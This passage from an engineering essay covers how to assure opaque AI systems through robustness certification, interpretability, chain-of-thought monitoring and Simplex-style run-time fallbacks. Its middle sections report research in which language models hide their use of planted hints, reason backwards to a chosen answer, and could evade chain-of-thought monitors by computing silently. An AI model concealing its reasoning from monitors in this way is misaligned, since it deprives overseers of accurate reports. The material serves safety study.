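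Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, offers one reply, first released in March 2026. It builds on a quick test of robustness that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. Suppose the pump network scores "healthy" 0.5 higher than "failing", and this lead can shrink by at most 4 for each unit of change in the input. If the input may change by 0.1, the lead can shrink by at most

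4 × 0.1 = 0.4

so "healthy" stays ahead and the test certifies the answer. Murray adds an allowance for the most that rounding could shift the result. With an allowance of 0.02 the total is 0.42, and the answer still passes. With an allowance of 0.15 the total is 0.55, which is more than the lead, so the program refuses to certify.

Murray also measured how much it matters that the older test ignores rounding. On three image networks trained in the ordinary way, a search found no false certificates at the usual sizes of change. False certificates did exist for changes many thousands to millions of times smaller than any of practical interest. When an adversary could alter the weights, though, up to about 8% of the certificates the older test gave to test images were false, and the altered networks were nearly as accurate as before. The new test rejects all the false certificates that the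 search found, takes milliseconds per image, and rejects few genuine certificates on most of the networks.

So the gap between the two networks matters mainly when the supplier is untrusted or two answers are nearly tied. Murray's method covers only fairly simple networks under standard rounding rules. A computer has checked the theory behind it step by step, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

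The verification competition has faced the same problem. One tool can prove a property while another finds an input that violates it by less than the rounding error. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small tolerance, so both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases may still give different results on another system.

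If the network is small, engineers can avoid most of these difficulties. They can prove a margin, for example that the spare flow is at least 0.5 kg/s at every load above 0.1 MW. They can also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, as Jia and Rinard suggest, and then verify the converted version.

A Safety Net has an advantage here, because its developers run the network on every grid point instead of reasoning about it. If they do this on the aircraft's own processor with the flight software, the results include the effects of rounding. At the speed the German researchers measured on a desktop computer, running all 36.5 million points of VCAS would take about 28 minutes. A processor a hundred times slower would need about two days. The developers would have to repeat the run after any change of processor or software, because if a single near-tie fell the other way, the corrections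 would miss the resulting error.

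## Recovering the working, and what it is worth

Engineers can check every answer a Safety Net gives without knowing how its network produces them, but few systems come with a complete table of right answers. Without one, it seems natural to ask for the system's working. People can try to recover it by examining the network's internals, or they can have the system write down its reasoning.

### A small network that adds

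Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analysed a network that adds two five-digit numbers. It is a single-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models. It reads a sum such as 12345 + 67890 one symbol at a time, then outputs the answer digit by digit from the left. There are 10 billion such sums, and the network was trained on fewer than two million of them, so it cannot simply have memorised the answers.

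Children learn to add from the right, because each column may pass a carry to the next one. The network calculates the leftmost digit first and finishes each digit just before it outputs it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, it uses only three columns:

- From the digit's own column, it takes the last digit of the sum and ignores any carry.
- From the next column to the right, it takes whether the two digits add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less than 9.
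- From the column after that, it takes whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.

A column that sums to exactly 9 matters because it passes on a carry only if it receives one. The three results can form 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the last stage of the network has memorised the right digit for each.

Three components called attention heads supply the three results. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average value and measured the network's error score on sums without carries. The score rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they replaced the output of the head that handles the digit's own column, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

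#### 445 + 555

The network therefore takes nothing from columns more than two places to the right, but a carry can travel further than that. The correct answer to 445 + 555 is 1000. Working through the network's method by hand gives 0000:

| Answer digit | Own column | Next column to the right | Column after that | Digit by this method | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9, no carry | 0 | 1 |
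| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10, carry | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10, carry | None | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10, so 0 | None | None | 0 | 0 |

For the hundreds digit, the carry from the units is within range and turns the 9 into a 10. For the thousands digit, the same carry starts three columns away, so the method misses it. If a plant used such a network to add the readings of two meters on the cooling loop, the network would give a total of zero for 445 litres and 555 litres.

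Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would do badly on sums like this, and experiments confirmed it. But they have not worked out how the network calculates the two leftmost digits, for which it uses more of its capacity, or shown by experiment that it memorises the 60 combinations.

#### Would ordinary tests have found the fault?

Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45 cases out of 100, and to exactly 9 in 10 cases out of 100. So a carry starts in a given column with probability 0.45 and crosses each further column with probability 0.1. For a carry that starts in the units and crosses all four remaining columns, as in 99999 + 1, the probability is

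0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045

or about once in 22,000 sums. A tester who tried 1,000 random sums would have a 96% chance of never meeting one.

However, this network already fails when a carry crosses two columns, and such a carry can start in the units, the tens or the hundreds, so the failure is much more common.

| The carry crosses at least | Probability | About once in | Chance that 1,000 random sums include none |
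|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 1.35% | 74 sums | 1 in 800,000 |
| Three columns | 2 × 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.09% | 1,100 sums | 41% |
| Four columns | 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0045% | 22,000 sums | 96% |

The estimate of 1.35% is close to the measured error rate. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) reports 12,621 wrong answers per million sums, or 1.26%, for a one-layer network of this kind.

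So an ordinary test of 1,000 sums would have shown about 13 errors, enough to reveal that the network was unreliable without inspecting it. The inspection explained why it failed. Without that explanation, a developer would probably have trained the network on more sums with long carries, or given its single layer more attention heads. Quirke and colleagues tried both, and neither reduced the error. Inspection would be more useful for a network that used one or two extra columns, because such a network would fail only in the cases on the last two rows of the table and could easily pass the test.

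A tester who understands addition might try 99999 + 1 anyway, because she can see from the specification alone that long carries are hard for any adding machine. But nobody has a specification that lists the hard cases for a network that diagnoses pumps from their sound.

### The repaired network and two wrong explanations

Quirke and colleagues went on to study 44 networks that add, subtract or do both. For five-digit addition, the smallest design that exceeded 99.999% accuracy had two layers with three attention heads in each. It uses its extra capacity for a circuit that classifies each column as a certain carry (10 or more), a possible carry (exactly 9) or no carry (8 or less). The circuit then settles the possible carries from right to left. In 445 + 555, the units are a certain carry, so the tens carry too, and then the hundreds. The network has therefore worked out the thousands digit,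 1, before it outputs anything.

The researchers tried two other explanations before this one. They first thought the larger network used the same operations as the one-layer network, only more accurately, but it did not have enough active parts at the right stage. They then proposed that it stored the full sum of each column, from 0 to 18, and worked out every digit at once. They found this scheme elegant and noted that it matched human ideas of good code, but experiments showed that the network still calculated its digits one by one.

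The elegant scheme would have produced correct answers, so testing the answers could not have ruled it out. To find the right explanation, the researchers had to interfere with the network, for example by copying the activity of one component from one sum into another and seeing which digits changed. Even in their final account, they could not tell whether the output of some components had two states or three.

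A correct method also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Quirke and colleagues found the same algorithm in all fifteen of their two-layer addition networks, which added numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Most of the networks made at most three errors per million sums, but one that added 14-digit numbers made 199. An auditor who had only identified the method would have approved that network too.

Nobody needs the working to check five-digit addition, because a computer that tests a million sums a second can try all 10 billion in under three hours. Addition of 15-digit numbers has 10³⁰ possible sums, which is too many to test, but an engineer who knows the method can at least choose the most revealing ones.

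### Inside a large language model

Language models are far harder to analyse, partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a tool that researchers built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They train a substitute that imitates parts of the model using up to 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a single question, they draw a diagram of how features contributed to the answer, leaving out the weaker links so that people can read it. Then they suppress features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

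They used this tool to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model follows two main paths in parallel. One path estimates the size of the total, which comes out near 92. The other works out only the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a total ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. That fits the diagram if the model in effect added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The diagram therefore seems broadly right but not exact.

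According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when the model is asked how it got 95, it instead describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

The model's account is still a valid check of this answer, because anyone who follows the school method will get 95. But it is a poor guide to future errors. An engineer who believed it would test sums with carries, but the method found inside the model suggests that the model could also be wrong by exactly 10 in a sum without carries, such as 41 + 54, if its estimate of the total were too low.

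Language models also do not all add in the same way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as positions on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by turning one number's position by the amount of the other number, as a clock hand at 9 moves to 2 when five hours pass.

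This kind of analysis is still far from covering everything a large model does. In a test on a smaller model, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original in only about half of cases. When studying a single question, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but they warn that the substitute may still produce them by a different mechanism. Their method also does not explain why the model moves information from one part of a text to another. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short, simple questions, and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a question of a few dozen words.

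Suppose the cooling program were a language model that received one question an hour. At three hours per question, analyzing a year of answers would take about 26,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 13 people. These estimates rest on methods from March 2025, and later tools may be much faster. But each diagram would still explain only one answer, after the model had given it.

### When written steps are not the steps taken

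Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. The model can use what it has already written as a person uses paper for long division, so the text may be part of the calculation, unlike an explanation it gives afterwards of how it got 95.

The working a model writes down sometimes matches the computation it performed. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, they found features inside it for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

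Backward reasoning could look convincing in the cooling loop. Suppose the question mentions that the pump's manufacturer suggests 40 kg/s, and a language model writes:

2000 / (4.186 × 12) = 39.8 kg/s

The arithmetic and the formula are correct, but someone has changed the permitted temperature rise from 10 K to 12 K. An engineer will notice this by comparing each number with the specification, but not by only checking that the steps follow from each other.

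#### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers measure how often this happens by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in earlier work by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than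 model size did.

These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same cases by three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An engineer who reads only the explanation given with an answer will therefore miss much of what the reasoning would have shown.

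Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems arise without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on naturally worded questions, models sometimes justified answers that came from a bias they never mentioned, or took plainly illogical shortcuts. Models that reason at length still did this, but less often.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave out a hint and still give a faithful account of its reasoning, because an account may be incomplete without being false. An engineer who overhears a colleague say "about 48" and then works out 47.8 from the heat balance need not mention the colleague. The argument seems right, so the hint experiments probably overstate how often written reasoning is false. But an incomplete account can still hurt someone who relies on it if it omits that the figure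 came from the pump's manufacturer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) takes the stricter view that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and warns that people increasingly rely on it in medicine, law and autonomous systems.

### Written reasoning as something to monitor

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that reasoning can reveal a good deal even when it leaves things out. A model can follow the professor's hint without writing anything, so there is no reason to expect its reasoning to mention the hint. But if the hint is a puzzle that the model can solve only by writing out the steps, it has to write them somewhere to use the hint.

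METR gave three models mathematics problems that the models could not solve without help, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, and others hid it in a calculation or a chain of emails. When a model gave the right answer, it must have used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps.

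They also had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. It still caught about 99% when the clues were simple enough to use without written steps.

Such a detector is less useful when the misconduct is rare. Suppose a plant's model uses a forbidden shortcut in one answer out of 1,000. In 100,000 answers, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 shortcuts but also raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a recalculation, but not if it stops the plant. METR's models were also following an unusual prompt that pushed them to use the clues, which may have made them more likely to disclose that they had used them.

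In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot (2026) repeated a related experiment on 11 newer models. Simple hints gave the answer directly, while complex ones required a calculation, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after division by 4, which gives 2, or option C. Simple hints raised the rate at which models silently chose the hinted answer by 3 percentage points for the least affected models and by 38 for GPT-5.5. Complex hints raised it by at most 5 points, and models that did follow them wrote out the calculation. The experiment cannot show whether the models that did not follow complex hints were unable to decode them silently or just less inclined to use them.

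Models differ in which calculations they can do without writing out the steps. Most models in Dhoot's test needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers and find the remainder after dividing the product by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Only the last two digits of each number affect that remainder, so these two models may have used a shortcut. If newer models can do more without writing, engineers cannot assume that a task that once required written steps will still require them.

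So far, models often write out steps they could have done silently. Dhoot found that they concealed their use of a hint less than 30% of the time on every task, including those that needed no written steps. But he warns that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against the programs that monitor them. Young cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

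Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a way to notice such a change in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They have a language model score written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly on difficult questions. Emmons and colleagues say the scores do not replace tests against a model trying to evade its monitors.

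An engineer could check these scores each time the supplier updates a model, and treat a fall as a reason to repeat the approval process. But high scores would not show that the model used the stated steps to reach its answer. A separate routine that printed "2000 / (4.186 × 10)" beside every correct flow would score perfectly on legibility and coverage, even though the model may not have calculated the flow that way.

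### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

In experiments, explanations often make people more willing to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. An imperfect explanation may therefore not help an engineer catch mistakes.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's responses when these included explanations, whether the responses were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

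Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had found much the same in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They asked people to judge the tone of product reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

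An overall score can hide this effect. Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. These are invented figures:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 760 of 950 (80%) | 855 of 950 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 79.0% | 87.5% |

She makes better decisions overall with explanations because she rejects fewer right answers. But she also accepts 30 wrong answers instead of 20, and on a cooling loop those are the mistakes that can burst a hose. Anyone who tests an explanation feature for safety work should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately.

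Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the route easier to check. They made little difference on easy mazes.

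By that standard, "2000 / (4.186 × 12) = 39.8" is a helpful explanation even though it is wrong, because an engineer can see in a few seconds that 12 should be 10. "The flow reflects the thermal load and the characteristics of the pump" is true of any flow, so it gives her nothing to check. An explanation like this can still satisfy a legal demand for transparency.

Suppliers can make matters worse by showing engineers only the best-looking answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* warns that if a system picks one answer from thousands of candidates, it may pick one whose reasoning is polished but incorrect.

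### Turning the working into tests and limits

The working is most useful when it leads to something an engineer can test. An engineer who knows that a network fails on long carries can write 1,000 such sums directly, whereas a random test would need about 22 million sums to include 1,000 with the longest carries. She should also keep some random sums, because the analysis may be wrong about where the errors are, as it was twice for the two-layer network.

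She can also use the working to narrow the operating domain. In the one-layer network, the known failures all require two neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. This happens in at most 4% of sums, and a simple program could send those to an ordinary calculator. She would still need evidence that the network gets the rest right. It would be more sensible to send every sum to the calculator, but a network may have the same kind of weakness in a job that no calculator can do.

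Written reasoning needs the same treatment. The engineer can recalculate each step and compare every assumption with the specification. If the steps and assumptions are all correct, she can rely on that answer, but she has to check the next one too. If the reasoning contains an error but the final figure is right, she should find out why, because the same error may produce a wrong figure when the inputs change.

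Inspection could help most with the network that analyzes pump sounds, because there is no specification to check its answers against. Suppose researchers find that it responds mainly to a hum from the motors at the plant where its developers made the training recordings. The engineer can check this by filtering the hum out of recordings from pumps that mechanics have already opened and running the network again. If its accuracy collapses, she learns that its 300 correct predictions are no evidence that it will work at a plant with different motors, before a bearing fails there.

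## Limiting the damage a wrong answer can do

Even after testing and inspection, some of an opaque system's wrong answers will reach the equipment, but engineers can design the plant so that these do little damage. In the usual design, the opaque system runs the equipment while a run-time monitor, which is an independent device or program, checks how close the equipment is to its safety limits. If it gets too close, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that people can prove safe. Safety then depends on the monitor, the simpler controller and the switch between controllers, so the owner needs to know much less about the opaque system.

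### A simple program behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design in a 2001 paper and called it the Simplex architecture. His doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. A team has a slow sorting program that it has proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The team runs the fast program first, but gives it access to the list only through a small verified routine that can reorder items but not add, delete or change them. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the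 result is always correct whatever the fast program does.

A pump or an aircraft is harder to protect, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking the state the command would put the equipment in. If the fallback could still keep the equipment stable from that state, the command is safe to carry out, even if it is a poor one. One of his examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. The pump as a whole has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's requests.

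He also cites the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight-control software. The normal set is complex and was new with the aircraft. The secondary set is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

An owner could instead spend the money on several complex programs that vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, reports Sha's view that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. Sha's model shows why. It assumes that a program fails more often the more complex it is, and less often the more effort its developers put in:

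chance of running without failure = e^(−kCt/E)

Suppose kCt/E is 0.1 when a team puts all its effort into one complex program. Here C is complexity, E is effort, t is running time and k is a constant.

| How the team spends its effort | Chance that the critical function fails |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs that vote, each with a third of the effort | 16.7% |
| A complex program with half the effort, and a core one-tenth as complex with the other half | 2.0% |

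The figure for voting depends on the three programs failing independently, which is optimistic. The figure for the simple core depends on the switch always working and on the core being able to keep the plant safe by itself. Because the complex program gets only half the effort in this option, it fails 18% of the time, and the plant falls back on the core more often.

### When the fallback has to take over

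The monitor must act while the fallback can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the equipment within those limits from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, a car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time.

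Suppose the cooling loop holds 5,000 kg of water, most of it in a tank, and the owner also lets the program control the valve that sends this water through the chillers. The program wrongly closes the valve. The water keeps circulating past the machine and taking up 2.0 MW, but it no longer loses any heat. If it mixes evenly, it warms by

2000 / (5000 × 4.186) = 0.096 K per second

The outlet water is normally at 30 °C, and the machine is damaged at 45 °C. The 15 K margin lasts about 157 seconds.

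The fallback is a standby cooler with its own valve and pump. It takes time to start, and the water warms in the meantime. These times are assumptions, and an engineer would measure them at the plant.

| Step | Time | Warming meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature sensor responds | 10 s | 1.0 K |
| The standby valve opens | 20 s | 1.9 K |
| The standby pump reaches full flow | 15 s | 1.4 K |
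| Total | 45 s | 4.3 K |

The monitor has to act within 112 seconds of the fault, because the last 45 seconds belong to the sensor, valve and pump. If the sensor can also read 0.5 K too low, the highest safe setting is

45 − 4.3 − 0.5 = 40.2 °C

However, the operating domain goes up to 2.4 MW. At that load the water warms by 0.115 K per second, or 5.2 K in 45 seconds, so the highest safe setting is 39.3 °C. A monitor set to 40 °C would pass a test at 2.0 MW but could act too late at full load. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general form of this calculation. Designers multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of a time step, then shrink the recoverable region by the result.

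The plant already has a separate trip that shuts the machine down at 40 °C. If the standby cooler started at 39.3 °C, the trip would almost always stop the machine before the cooler could take effect. To avoid that, the water has to stay below 40 °C while the cooler starts, even if one sensor reads 0.5 K low and the other 0.5 K high:

40 − 5.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 33.8 °C

The engineer might choose 33.5 °C, which leaves the opaque program only 3.5 K above normal before it loses control. Each protective layer reduces the temperature range available to the layer in front of it, and an owner who wants to use more of the range has to buy faster valves and pumps or better sensors.

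#### A better prediction

A fixed margin has to allow for the worst case at every moment. The monitor can instead predict where the proposed command would lead. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor calculates the state one control period ahead and switches to the fallback if that state would lie outside the safe region. The cooling program could then keep control at 35 °C if it had just opened the chiller valve fully, though the monitor would need a trustworthy model of the plant to predict the result. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the switching rule can only be as good as the description of what the fallback can recover from.

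In the same path-tracking paper, the monitor waits for the equipment to settle before it returns control. Without that wait in the cooling loop, the standby cooler would bring the water down to 33.4 °C, the opaque program would take over and close the valve again, and the standby pump would keep stopping and starting until its motor overheated. It seems wiser there to allow one automatic return and then require a person to find out what happened.

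### Faults that the temperature sensor would miss

Suppose the program stops the main pump instead of closing the chiller valve. The tank no longer helps, because only the water inside the machine takes up the heat. If that is 100 kg, it warms by

2000 / (100 × 4.186) = 4.8 K per second

The hottest water in the machine goes from 30 to 45 °C in about three seconds and could boil in about 15 seconds. But the temperature sensor is further along the outlet pipe, and no hot water is flowing past it, so it still reads about 30 °C and neither the standby cooler nor the trip activates.

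No temperature setting would fix this. The engineer needs a sensor that detects low flow and cuts the machine's power directly, since the standby cooler takes far too long to start. If the sensor and the power switch take two seconds in total, the water warms by 9.6 K and stays below 45 °C. So one plant can need a separate monitor and fallback for each of two mistakes by the same program.

The temperature sensor would also miss water that is too cold. In a room at 25 °C and 60% humidity, moisture condenses on any surface below about 17 °C. A program that saved energy by sending water at 15 °C could leave electrical parts wet without breaking any high-temperature limit.

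A physical fault can make the calculation wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second rule for such cases, based on a monitor of how far the plant departs from its expected behaviour. If a leak drains half the water from the cooling loop, the rest warms twice as fast, rising 8.6 K in 45 seconds at 2.0 MW. From 33.5 °C it would reach 42.1 °C before the standby cooler took effect, so the trip would have to stop the machine. A monitor that compared the measured rate of warming with the expected rate could raise an alarm earlier.

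The protection also has to keep running when the opaque program crashes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the controller, monitor and fallback share an operating system, they all stop when it fails. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. His group planned to build the simple part directly into a chip, where operating-system faults could not affect it. In the cooling loop, the engineer can use separate hardware and wire it so that a lost signal starts the standby cooler.

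### Run-time assurance in aviation

In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance. ASTM, an American standards organisation, published its first standard for it, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a "complex function", such as a learned autopilot, that nobody can verify by the usual methods. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included people from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, wrote a paper on the revision.

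A safety monitor checks the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. As ASTM describes it, the monitor disengages the function if it is malfunctioning or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, then starts a recovery function. ASTM requires the run-time assurance components to meet the design assurance level set by the safety assessment. If an error could destroy the aircraft, developers must do the hardest assurance work on the monitor and recovery function.

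Airliners had a similar arrangement before the standard existed. Sha describes an autopilot certified to level A, the strictest, that takes steering commands from a guidance system too complex to certify above level C.

ASTM's worked examples include a ground collision avoidance system, which takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. In Auto GCAS, the automatic system for fighter jets, the fallback is a single predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up. The system doesn't have to infer what the pilot was trying to do, but it does need data on where the ground is and how much height the manoeuvre takes. If it acts too early, it interrupts low flying that the pilot intended.

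*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to the fallback. One requires strong proof for the fallback, monitor and switching logic, while the other does not assume that the fallback is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their system checks a planned sequence of fallback commands while the equipment runs and stores the sequence if it is safe. If a later check fails or takes too long, the equipment carries out the last stored sequence. They used this method to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

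The fallback can then be an opaque system too. But the proof depends on the checker's model of the aircraft, and the computer has to finish the check in time. A fixed manoeuvre or a standby pump is less flexible but much easier to test. For equipment with an obvious safe state, the first school's approach seems better.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres are a real case similar to the cooling loop. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped build a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to follow its advice. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in those cooling systems. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system control the equipment directly.

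*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, cloud software took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature, and the AI system chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. A local control system checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

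The system had eight safety mechanisms. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and two separate layers checked the rest. Continuous monitoring checked for constraint violations and, if it found one, moved the plant to a neutral state. The handover was gradual to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software and the building stayed in constant communication, conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

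The confidence estimate came from the system itself, and a network can be confidently wrong, so it was a weaker safeguard than the local checks and backup rules. These did not depend on the network being right, so they resemble Simplex most closely. They also had to handle anything urgent, because the cloud software ran on a five-minute cycle and might not send its next command until well after the 157-second margin in the example loop had run out.

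Direct control improved energy efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later, measured against past performance. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. One operator was surprised that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. That saved energy, but an engineer would want to know whether anyone had set a minimum water temperature beforehand.

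The savings are the company's own figures. The article doesn't report how often the system violated a constraint or handed over to the backup, which would be more useful to a safety assessor than the energy figures. In 2022, Luo and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that a later version saved about 9% and 13% in trials at two commercial sites.

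### Controlling fusion plasmas

Fusion experiments leave much less time to recover. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. If control fails, the plasma can collapse in a disruption, which dumps its heat into the walls and puts large forces on the vessel within milliseconds.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments with such a controller, a neural network trained in a simulator and then run on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network commanded all 19 magnetic control coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the network at a time set in advance. A Simplex monitor, by contrast, switches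 away from a learned controller when danger approaches.

Seo and colleagues (2024) used a network for a narrower task in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. The network adjusted only the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. It was meant to keep the predicted likelihood of a tearing instability, which can lead to a disruption, below a threshold. DIII-D's existing control system turned the network's requests into commands for the coils and beams. A bad request could still have caused a disruption, but the network could not command a coil directly.

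Both machines are experimental and run in short pulses, so the researchers could stop and examine the results after each one. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building SPARC, a tokamak meant to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. A disruption in a machine like SPARC would release far more energy than one in TCV. For ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, designers plan a last layer of protection that injects frozen pellets when a disruption can no longer be avoided. The pellets can't save the plasma, but they spread the heat to protect the machine.

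### Safe use of AI or safe AI

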